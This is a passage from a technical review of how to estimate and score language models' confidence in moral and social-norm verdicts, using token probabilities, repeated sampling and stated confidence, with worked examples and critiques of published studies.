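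The paper's text and tables disagree in several places, and one disagreement affects a main claim. Tuned Mistral's loss on the Dilemmas is 0.6699 in the text but 0.6999 in the table, and only 0.6999 fits the 1.26% improvement the table lists. The abstract describes tuned Mistral as on par with GPT-4o. That is true if the loss is 0.6699, but 0.6999 is worse than both GPT-4o's loss and the loss from always predicting 50/50. The discussion of the tuned models' results on the Anecdotes quotes losses that the tables list under Dilemmas. The Llama model is version 3.1 in the text and version 3 in the tables.

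The study's second measure, the Dirichlet-multinomial loss, grows with the number of votes, because an exact count is harder to predict when the votes can split in more ways. A model that treats every possible vote share as equally likely has a loss of ln 6 = 1.79 on a case with five votes and ln 101 = 4.62 on one with 100. The Dilemmas have five or ten votes each, while some Anecdotes have thousands. The untuned open models had losses between 3.5 and 4.7 on the Dilemmas and between 10.9 and 12.9 on the Anecdotes. Senthilkumar and colleagues conclude that models are less well calibrated on long stories, but the comparison is weak evidence about calibration because the vote counts differ so much.

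Newer models also give too little probability to minority verdicts. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models' probabilities with the share of people who made each choice. GPT and Claude 4.5 models often agreed with people's choices but had high cross-entropy. People scored 0.6 on a measure of how much of the probability lies near an even split, while these models scored 0.2 or less.

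### What feedback training does to token probabilities

Part of this overconfidence probably comes from how developers turn a text predictor into a chat model. They first pretrain on a vast range of text to produce a base model, then tune it on example answers. Often they then train it on human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and further training raises the probability of answers that the second model scores highly.

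Pretraining encourages calibration because it minimises cross-entropy. If a model gives 0.7 to answers that turn out right 60% of the time, its average loss is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 0.6 would cut the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that pretraining removes easily corrected errors like this one, provided the model can predict which answer it will give before it starts writing. Base models in their tests were well calibrated on trivia and maths questions when they answered directly, but poorly calibrated on the maths questions when they reasoned in writing first.

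Rewards, by contrast, can push a model to be certain even when raters are split. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer "It's rude" and 40% prefer "It's okay", and each answer's reward equals the share who prefer it. If the model answers "It's rude" with probability p, its average reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which limits the push without reversing it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them also reward confident guessing.

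In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model had a calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and that the error rose to 0.074 after the later stages of training.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, repeated the comparison on six newer open models. Tuned models normally receive their input in a chat template, which marks who is speaking, so they tested each tuned model with and without the template to separate its effect from that of the training. Calibration error averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it, so the training accounted for most of the increase. Accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points over the same steps. The increase in error varied widely between models. Error rose from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and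 from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

Evidence is mixed on which stage of training makes models poorly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained on preferences was much worse calibrated than the base model or the version tuned only on example answers. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that tuning on example answers also causes overconfidence, which it attributes to differences between the examples and the test questions.

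The results of *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) are consistent with that explanation. The paper took a Qwen model already trained with reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) and tuned it on example answers to the same kinds of task as the test. Calibration error fell to 0.034. A developer with enough human votes on moral questions could try the same approach.

These experiments mostly used questions with a correct answer. The damage could be greater for moral verdicts, because the reward in the example above favours certainty, which does the most harm where people disagree. None of these studies tested that inference.

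Raising the temperature can improve calibration without retraining the model. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that a feedback-trained model looked badly miscalibrated, but that dividing its scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several different tests. The paper also warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that no single temperature can correct. For a two-way moral choice, changing the temperature moves all confidence levels toward or away from 0.5 without changing their order, so it can't improve a model's metacognitive sensitivity.

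## Estimating confidence by sampling repeated answers

When a company hides its model's token probabilities, or the model reasons in writing before it answers, a tester can ask the same question many times and use how often the answers agree as a measure of the model's confidence.

### The procedure

1. Set the temperature to 1, so that the program picks tokens according to the model's unscaled probabilities.
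2. Ask the question n times, in a new conversation each time, so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.
3. Group the answers by verdict. "It's rude" and three paragraphs that end by recommending an apology both count as "rude".
4. Divide the size of the largest group by n.

If 16 of 20 answers amount to "rude", the model's verdict is "rude" and its confidence is 0.8. Ten answers per question is a common choice, and the one made by Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*

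Grouping answers is easy when the model must reply with a label, but free text can be hard to classify. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models posts from r/AmItheAsshole without any instructions, then had another model sort the replies into the forum's five verdicts. In a human check of 100 replies, agreement was 66.1% on the five verdicts but 88.7% on whether the reply blamed the post's author. Sorting errors can make a consistent model look uncertain, so testers who collect free-text answers should probably sort them into two verdicts instead of five.

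Refusals need their own group when a tester sorts the sampled answers by verdict. About 21% of the models' free-text replies to unaltered posts gave no verdict. Suppose a model answers "rude" 12 times, answers "okay" three times and declines to judge five times. Its agreement rate is 0.6 if the tester includes the refusals in the total and 0.8 if they are dropped.

### How temperature changes the agreement rate

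Lowering the temperature makes the most likely verdict more frequent. For two verdicts of one token each, a verdict with probability p at temperature 1 has this probability at temperature T:

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

| Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.999 |

At temperature 0 the program always picks the likeliest token, so the agreement rate is close to 1 however uncertain the model is.

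Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at a temperature of 0.4 and found that GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. But a verdict that has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 would come out the same in all three runs 91% of the time at temperature 0.4, compared with 52% at temperature 1. Both models would therefore probably look less certain at temperature 1.

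The formula can't convert the agreement rate for longer answers, because temperature affects every token of a written argument, including the ones that determine which side it takes. A tester has to sample these answers at temperature 1 from the start.

A related setting, top-p, can also hide uncertainty. With top-p at 0.95, the program samples only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them for their probabilities to total at least 0.95. If a model gives "rude" a probability of 0.96, "okay" can never appear. Setting top-p to 1 turns this filter off.

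### How many answers to sample

If a model gives a verdict 90% of the time, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that ten answers will all give that verdict. Ten matching answers therefore don't show that the model is certain. The table shows what can be concluded from a unanimous sample. Its last column gives a conventional lower limit on the true rate, which is the rate at which n answers would all agree only 5% of the time.

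| Answers (n) | Chance that all agree if the true rate is 0.9 | Lowest plausible true rate if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.55 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.74 |
| 30 | 4% | 0.90 |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 0.97 |

Sampling too few answers can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model gives its usual verdict 90% of the time on each of 1,000 acts, and 900 of those usual verdicts match the human standard. With ten answers per act, all ten will agree on about 350 acts, which gives a confidence of 1.0, but only about 90% of those verdicts will match. The model looks overconfident by 0.1 on these acts only because of sampling noise.

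Small samples also inflate low confidence, because the tester picks the most common verdict after seeing the answers. When a model is split exactly 50 to 50, the most common verdict averages 62% of the answers in a sample of ten and still averages 54% in a sample of 100. One remedy is to take the verdict from one answer and measure how often the other answers agree with it. To test whether a model's uncertainty predicts changes of verdict, van Nuenen and Sachdeva similarly took the verdict from the first of 15 runs and measured uncertainty on the other 14.

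### When sampling is worth the cost

If a model answers with a one-token label without reasoning first, and its token probabilities are public, the tester can read the label's exact probability from a single run. Sampling a hundred answers would only estimate it, with a standard error of 0.03 if the true probability is 0.9.

Sampling is useful when users will see a reasoned or free-text answer, because the verdict in such an answer often differs from a forced verdict. On 100 unaltered posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Chance variation explains only part of this, since three runs of the same prompt disagreed on about 8% of posts. Letting the models reply freely changed 55% of verdicts, although some of those changes may be errors in sorting the replies into verdicts.

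Reasoning may make little difference on easy cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five recent models' verdicts on 100 scenarios with and without a reasoning step. All five agreed on 79 scenarios when they answered immediately, and reasoning led one model to dissent on four of those.

Sampled answers can also show why a model is uncertain. Nan and colleagues asked a model who was prime minister of Canada in 1920. Some answers named Robert Borden and others named Arthur Meighen, who took over that July, so the answers differed because the question was ambiguous. They had a second model read each set of conflicting answers and judge whether the disagreement came from an ambiguous question or missing knowledge. Clarifying the questions reduced uncertainty sharply where the second model had labelled them ambiguous, but had little effect where it had attributed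 the disagreement to missing knowledge. Reading the answers about the ignored phone call could show whether the "okay" answers all assume that the call came during working hours.

### MoralChoice

MoralChoice, a 2023 survey by Scherrer and colleagues, is an early large application of repeated sampling to moral questions. It contains 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether a driver should wait for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life. Three annotators checked each low-ambiguity scenario, and the researchers removed any that most annotators found ambiguous. The researchers wrote 100 of the high-ambiguity scenarios by hand, generated the rest with a language model and reviewed the results themselves.

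The researchers gave 28 models each scenario in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the two actions. The templates asked for a letter, the full text of the chosen action, or a comparison of the two actions. At temperature 1, the researchers sampled five answers per form for low-ambiguity scenarios and ten for high-ambiguity ones, for a total of 30 or 60 answers per scenario from each model. The share of a model's answers to one form that choose an action estimates the action likelihood for that form, and the average over the six forms is the marginal action likelihood.

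The study measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 1 for an even split between two actions. Averaging a model's choices over question forms before calculating entropy can hide the difference between an unsure model and an inconsistent one. Suppose one model chooses each action half the time in every form, while another chooses Action 1 95% of the time in three forms and 5% of the time in the other three. Both have a marginal action likelihood of 0.5 and an entropy of 1. But if the tester calculates entropy for each form separately and then averages the results, the unsure model still gets 1 and the inconsistent one gets 0.29.

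Both patterns occurred among six small models that were unusually uncertain on low-ambiguity scenarios. Three OpenAI models were confident in each question form but changed their answers between forms, while one Google model and two from BigScience were consistently unsure. Small samples exaggerate the first pattern. Five answers from a model with a true 80/20 split have an average entropy of 0.55 instead of 0.72, so each form looks more certain than it is. Missing answers make a model look less certain, because Scherrer and colleagues recorded a likelihood of 0.5, the same as an even split, whenever a model gave no valid answer in some form.

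Seven models remained fairly certain on high-ambiguity scenarios: OpenAI's text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Claude Instant 1.1, and Google's PaLM 2 and Flan-T5-XL. Their average entropy was about 0.7, which corresponds to roughly an 80/20 split. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences gave some of these models their clear leanings, although Flan-T5-XL was tuned only on academic tasks.

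To tell whether an 80/20 split is overconfident, we would need to know how people would vote, which MoralChoice didn't record for these scenarios. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) still uses all 1,367 MoralChoice questions to measure how often two models choose the same action.

### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues compared models' sampled answers with people's votes. They collected posts from r/AmItheAsshole published between July and December 2024, along with the verdicts in direct replies. Because models may recognise such posts from their training data, and their answers tend to favour the narrator, the researchers had GPT-4o mini retell each post without the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it never identified as coming from the forum. The resulting Moral Dilemma Dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per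 dilemma, each recorded as "acceptable" or "unacceptable".

People voted on the original posts, but models judged the retellings, so detail lost in retelling could explain part of any gap. The researchers checked this by giving the originals to one group of readers and the retellings to another. The two groups' answers to questions about the story agreed 86% to 92% of the time.

With as many model answers as human judgments for each dilemma, the researchers calculated the total variation distance from the shares that said "acceptable":

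Δ = |human share − model share|

The table gives some of the models' averages over all dilemmas, taken from the 2025 version of the paper. The council is a pool of models that take turns answering.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| o1 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |

GPT-4o mini's average error of 0.25 is no better than two simple programs would achieve. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of agreement, from 50–60% of people choosing the majority verdict to 90–100%. A program that answered "acceptable" exactly half the time would be off by about 0.05 at the 50–60% level and 0.45 at the 90–100% level, for an average of about 0.25. A program that always gave the human majority's verdict would be off by about 0.45 at the 50–60% level and 0.05 at the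 90–100% level, for the same average.

The models closely matched human judgments on cases where people agreed, but not on the most divided cases, where even the council missed by about 0.30 and the GPT models missed by 0.34. Sampling noise explains little of this, because 32 answers from a model whose true rate exactly matched an even human split would miss by only 0.07 on average. The GPT models' error is also much closer to that of the program that always gives one verdict (0.45) than to that of the program that answers 50/50 (0.05).

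A critic could object that one model's random variation isn't comparable to disagreement among many people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* defends the comparison by arguing that a single deployed system may answer the same question for many users, so its spread of answers matters in practice. This is a good reason to compare how often the model and people give each answer when the goal is to represent a range of views, but it doesn't show that the model's variation comes from considering the reasons people disagree about.

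Russo and colleagues also tried to make the models' answers more varied. Assigning the model an age and gender did no better than using the plain GPT models. Their Dynamic Moral Profiling method worked much better. For each answer, it draws a few values, such as autonomy or honesty, according to how often people invoked them on that topic, and prompts the model to judge by those values. The average gap fell from 0.22 for the council to 0.08, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 0.24 to 0.11.

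At the most divided level, the reported gap was 0.05, below the 0.07 expected from sampling noise alone, so the reported figure needs checking. Because the variation comes from the changing prompts, the method is better suited to predicting vote shares than to measuring a model's confidence in its own verdict.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

The main weakness of the agreement rate is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a model is asked 20 times about a basketball player who fakes a foul and always answers "It's okay", while 90 of 100 people call the act wrong. The model's confidence is 1.0, but only 10% of people share its verdict. Asking 2,000 times would produce the same verdict with a smaller margin of error. Training a model to answer more consistently would raise its agreement rate without necessarily making its verdicts more accurate.

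MoralChoice contains cases of this kind. At least seven of the 28 models gave a probability above 0.75 to faking a foul for a free throw, although annotators had judged playing fairly clearly preferable. The same was true of dealing oneself better cards from the bottom of the deck and of taking a shortcut in a marathon. These probabilities are averages over six question forms, so the wording of any one form is unlikely to explain them.

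Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied repeated mistakes on trivia and science questions. They call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers and the model's most likely answer all mean the same thing and are wrong. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or became slightly more so. Sampling may therefore miss a growing share of the remaining errors as models improve.

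They also tested how well disagreement between samples separates right answers from wrong ones, measured as the probability that a right answer shows less disagreement than a wrong one, with 0.5 equal to guessing. The result was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low scores follow largely from the definition, since an error counts as self-consistent only if all the samples agree. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes complete agreement more common than it would be at 1.

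Reasoning can make a model's wrong answers more alike. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same maths or science question match. The tests used two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, keeping everything else about each model the same. The chance of a match rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.59 to 0.77 on one set of ten-option questions. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, but it makes agreement between repeated answers weaker evidence that an answer is right.

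Confidence is even harder to estimate this way for moral verdicts with only two options. When a model guesses on a ten-option question, its answers will usually vary, so the tester can tell from the low agreement that something is wrong. If the only options are "rude" and "okay", any two wrong answers match, and ten coin flips would produce at least eight matching answers 11% of the time.

A second model can catch some repeated mistakes. Of the questions to which Qwen2.5 14B consistently gave the same wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This may help less with moral questions, where models can lean the same way. On MoralChoice's high-ambiguity scenarios, the choices of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the two Claude models were strongly correlated, at 0.75 or more for every pair.

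## Asking the model to state its confidence

The simplest way to get a confidence estimate from a model is to ask for one. This works on any model that answers in text, including models that reason before answering and models whose makers hide token probabilities. It takes one run, compared with ten or more for sampling. But the model writes the estimate as part of its answer, so the estimate can be wrong like anything else it writes.

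### A prompt for a norm judgment

A prompt about the ignored phone call could read:

> A person with a free evening ignores a phone call from a friend. Is this rude or okay? Reply with one of those two words. On the next line, give the probability, from 0 to 100, that most adults in the United States would choose the same word. Write only the number.

The prompt lets the model choose its verdict but specifies whose agreement the number refers to. If the prompt asked only "How sure are you?", a reply of 60 could mean either a vote share or the model's own uncertainty. To get a vote share, the tester should ask how many of 100 adults would choose the same verdict. A model that knows people are split 60 to 40, and sides with the majority, should answer 60 to that question and close to 100 when asked how sure it is that most people would choose the same verdict.

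How sure people feel about a verdict is separate from how many people share it. In a forum thread that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, 54% of commenters blamed the thread's author, but only 39% of that majority were certain of their verdict, compared with 90% of the minority.

A tester can also ask for the verdict first and the model's confidence in a second message, so that the confidence question doesn't influence the verdict. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that asking for confidence changed the share of tweets that models labelled as offensive or hateful, in different directions for different models. For the second message, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the wording "Provide the probability that your guess is correct" and sets the temperature to 0. This message shouldn't cast doubt on the verdict, because models sometimes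 change their verdicts under social pressure.

A third version asks the model for a probability for every option, including those it rejects. Michael and colleagues did this for their multiple-choice questions. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer and rescaled the probabilities when they didn't add up to 1. If a model gives "rude" 80% and "okay" 40%, its confidence in "rude" is 80/120, or 0.67.

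The model can also choose a phrase, such as "fairly sure", from a list. Phrases are natural to read but don't correspond to a fixed probability. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) represent each phrase by a distribution of probabilities instead of a single number, because people use "high confidence" for a range, such as 80% to 100%, and readers interpret the same phrase differently.

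With enough labelled cases, a tester can find out what a phrase like "fairly sure" means for a particular model by counting how often verdicts given with that phrase match the human standard. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* did the equivalent for four models that rated their confidence in classes. Using the midpoint of each class as the confidence gave a calibration error between 0.16 and 0.27. Fitting the classes to the models' actual accuracy on separate questions reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.032. A user without such data still has to guess what the phrase means.

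### Why the number can differ from the model's other signals

When a model calls an act "rude" and states its confidence as "90", it produces both answers by picking likely tokens. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training text teaches models how people talk about their confidence, but not how often such claims turn out to be right.

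Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, on 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence 97.7% of the time and was right 57.2% of the time. The chance that a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one was 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. On the same scale, a measure based on the token probabilities at the start of the answer scored 0.70, and simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations scored up to 0.84. The model's internal state therefore contained information about its errors that was missing from its stated confidence.

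*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested models on ten-option exam questions that they got right only 16% to 29% of the time. Their stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their token probabilities. Earlier studies conflict on whether stated confidence or token probability is better calibrated in general.

Stated confidence also responds to cues unrelated to accuracy. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, told three models from 2024 to play an expert or a layman. The models stated higher confidence as experts, although their accuracy was similar in both roles. A prompt that opens with "You are an expert in ethics" might likewise raise a model's stated confidence in its moral verdicts without making them more accurate.

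Another possible cause of overconfidence is that the model has already committed to an answer when it states its confidence. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing two prompts. In one, the model answered ten questions and estimated how many it got right. In the other, it estimated how many it could answer correctly without answering them. On PhD-level chemistry questions, GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.31 with the first prompt and 0.16 with the second. But Claude 3 Sonnet's error on college biology, which was easy for it, rose from 0.08 to 0.17. Leaving out the answers seems to lower confidence generally, which helps only where confidence was too high. The method also gives one estimate for all ten questions, so it can't show which verdicts are doubtful.

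The mechanism is unsettled. Cacioli cites a 2026 study by Kumaran and colleagues that found that models compute their confidence while they generate the answer and retrieve it later. In another 2026 study he cites, Seo and colleagues attribute overconfidence mainly to models stating a number that doesn't depend on the answer they gave. If Seo and colleagues are right, making the model's stated confidence depend more on its answer should help, which is nearly the opposite of asking for confidence without an answer.

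### Round numbers and a remedy

Models tend to state the same few confidence values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B, an open model, label text from four datasets. On SST-2, where the task is to tell positive sentences from negative ones, the model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. Across the four datasets, the five most common values made up an average of 92% of those it gave.

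This clustering makes it hard to set a cutoff. When the researchers discarded the least confident 23.6% of the SST-2 labels, the rest were 97.9% accurate. To get above 98% accuracy, they had to discard 39.7%, because the model gave no confidence values between those two cutoffs. A filter for a software agent's actions would have the same problem, since it would have to treat all verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% alike.

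Their remedy uses the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to the digits it could have written instead. Averaging over those gives a finer number:

confidence in percent = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9.

Suppose the model writes "95" as its confidence in a verdict. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.7 and 8 a probability of 0.3. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.8 and 0 a probability of 0.2. Weighting each digit by its probability gives 63 + 24 = 87 for the tens and 4 for the units, so the confidence is 91%. If the model also wrote "95" for a second verdict, with the same units probabilities but 0.99 on the 9 and 0.01 on the 8, the confidence in that verdict would be 93.9%.

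The formula is an approximation because the units digit may depend on the tens digit. A company's interface normally returns probabilities only for the text the model wrote, so the tester can't see which units digit would have followed a different tens digit. The error is small because the tens digit has the larger effect on the result. The formula also works only if the model writes each digit as a separate token, and it can't return 100%.

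With this method, Qwen3-32B's confidence took at least 630 different values on each dataset, and the researchers could reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 by discarding 28.1% of labels instead of 39.7%. The average calibration error hardly changed, going from 0.235 to 0.234. Averaging over digits separates cases that share a round number, but a model that is overconfident at 95% will usually still be overconfident at 91%. The method also requires token probabilities, so it can't be used with models that don't provide them, which are the models where stated confidence is most needed.

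### Overconfidence on hard and easy questions

In a preregistered study, with analyses chosen in advance, Michael and colleagues found an average overconfidence of 9 percentage points. They compared five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with six chat models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1. The six sets of questions covered true-or-false trivia, science trivia, logic problems from a law school admission test, reading comprehension, spotting false answers, and predicting lifespans. All of these questions have factual answers, so the study provides no evidence about moral judgments.

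The models were overconfident on the hard logic problems and underconfident on easier tests. This fits a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect. To isolate it, the researchers designed the lifespan task so that difficulty could vary while the question stayed the same. A model receives a person's sex and current minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability.

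When the guess had to be within one year, models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the actual probability of a correct guess was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. From the hardest version to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points but stated confidence rose by only 46. If confidence changes less than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even if the model isn't overconfident overall.

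Reasoning models did much better than chat models on this task. Their calibration error averaged 0.037, versus 0.150 for the chat models, and the correlation between their stated and actual probabilities was 0.94, versus 0.48. They also relied less on round numbers. Multiples of 5% made up 61% of their stated confidences, compared with 91% for the chat models. It isn't clear that reasoning caused the difference, because the chat models were also prompted to work step by step, and they included older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B.

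### Evidence on moral questions

No published study appears to have asked models to give a number for their confidence in moral verdicts and scored those numbers against human judgments. The studies that come close instead used repeated sampling of answers (Russo and colleagues) or answer probabilities (Senthilkumar and colleagues; *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*). *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) asked models to state their confidence on a task it classifies as ethical knowledge, but the questions come from a business ethics exam with an answer key. According to *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), Falk and Lapesa (2025) compared human and model uncertainty about which moral values a text expresses and found that complex text raised both. They used models fine-tuned for the task, not general chat models.

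The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026), which had 19 language models, many of them current, label text for 18 tasks and state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label. Some tasks involve social norms, such as rating politeness, recognising implicit hate speech and predicting whether a conversation will turn toxic. Across the 15 tasks in the main comparison, the median calibration error ranged from 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.333 for GPT-5.6 Luna. On the median task, GPT-5.6 Sol was at least 90% confident on 76% of items and was right on 74% of those. Claude Opus 5 was that confident on only 26% of items and was right on 86% of those.

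These results show that some recent models can state fairly well-calibrated confidence in their social judgments, so the overconfidence of older models isn't inevitable. But the study scored each label against one agreed answer, so it doesn't show whether a model would state 60% confidence when six in ten people call an act rude.

Models' stated confidence probably clusters on round numbers for moral questions as it does for factual ones, because the clustering occurs across very different tasks and seems to reflect how models write numbers. The hard-easy effect may also carry over, with contested acts in place of hard questions. If a model's stated confidence changes too little with human agreement, it will be overconfident on divided cases and underconfident on clear ones.

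The size of the overconfidence measured on one set of questions can't be applied to another, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Ibrahim and Zaki give the example of Jev, a commercial model built to return a choice and a confidence score instead of text. Its calibration error was 0.063 on recognising features of Indian English but 0.538 on judging empathy in peer-support conversations. They recommend checking confidence against a small set of human labels for each new kind of judgment.

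The advantage of reasoning models is also uncertain for moral verdicts. The lifespan task is the best factual parallel to a contested act, because nobody can know when one person will die or how one random judge will vote, so a good forecaster has to report the actual share of people or judges. But a model can calculate lifespans from life tables, which may have been in its training data, and no such table exists for people's views on ignored phone calls.

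### Hedging and refusals

A model may also express doubt in its wording ("this could come across as rude") or decline to give a verdict. Some testers have a second model score this wording. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes a prompt that asks for a number from 0 to 100 based only on how confident a sentence sounds.

A model's wording is often a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In an example from *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 correctly and consistently answered a question about how to bring on a sneeze, but its use of phrases like "I think" sharply lowered its score. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it used emphatic wording, and that two Llama models were no more accurate.

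Hedges in moral answers are also ambiguous, because "some people would find this rude" can be a confident report that people disagree. Hedging also varies with how a story is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured assertiveness in models' explanations by subtracting the number of words such as "perhaps" from the number of words such as "clearly". Retelling a post in the third person made the explanations more assertive, but only by 0.08 words per 100. A difference that small can matter in an average over thousands of explanations, but it is almost useless for interpreting a single verdict.

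Refusals can distort a calibration score because a reply such as "I can't judge that" could count as complete certainty, count as complete uncertainty or be left out, depending on the study. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* includes a scoring prompt that assigns the maximum decisiveness, 1.0, to a reply that dodges the question. Scherrer and colleagues recorded missing answers as 0.5, and Michael and colleagues dropped 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

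The prompt strongly affects how often models decline to give a verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, the share of replies without a verdict fell from 21% for free-form replies to 0.2% when the prompt asked for an explanation followed by a verdict. Some models give a verdict but decline to estimate their confidence, as DeepSeek V3.2 did on 55% of Ibrahim and Zaki's items. A tester should report the rates of missing verdicts and missing confidence estimates alongside the calibration error, since a model that doesn't answer on contested acts will look better calibrated on the rest.

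## Scoring and comparing the three estimates

A tester who has a token probability, an agreement rate and a stated confidence for the same verdicts can use standard measures to compare how well each predicts human judgment. Which estimate predicts best can depend on the measure and on the human standard used.

### Ten invented judgments

The numbers in this example are invented. A model and 20 people each judge the same ten acts. The token probability comes from a forced one-word answer, the agreement rate from ten replies with written reasoning, and the stated confidence from a follow-up question. All three refer to the same verdict. The vote share is the fraction of the 20 people who agreed with the model's verdict, so a share below 0.5 means most people disagreed.

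| Act and model's verdict | Vote share | Token probability | Agreement rate | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping a queue: wrong | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Reading a partner's messages: wrong | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Keeping a lost wallet: wrong | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Ignoring a friend's call on a free evening: rude | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Skipping a cousin's wedding for a concert: rude | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
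| Refusing to lend a brother money: okay | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Criticising a friend's haircut: rude | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Leaving a party without a goodbye: okay | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Passing on an unwanted gift: rude | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Faking a foul in a game: okay | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The majority agrees with eight of the ten verdicts. The exceptions are the unwanted gift and the faked foul.

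### What each measure captures and misses

To compute calibration error, the tester sorts the N verdicts into bins of similar confidence. In each bin b, which holds n_b verdicts, the tester compares mean confidence with the share of verdicts that match the majority:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share that match − mean confidence|

We use two bins, one for confidence below 0.75 and one for the rest. Only one token probability is in the lower bin, the 0.70 for the unwanted gift. The majority disagrees with that verdict, so the gap between confidence and agreement is 0.70. The other nine token probabilities average 0.944, and the majority agrees with 8/9 of those verdicts, so the gap is 0.056. The calibration error for the token probabilities is 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.056 = 0.12.

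Stated confidence does better. Its calibration error is zero because all ten values are in the upper bin and average 0.80, and 80% of the verdicts match. But stated confidence is 0.80 for both jumping a queue and faking a foul, so it doesn't help identify which verdict fails to match. A model that always reported its average accuracy would also have a calibration error of zero.

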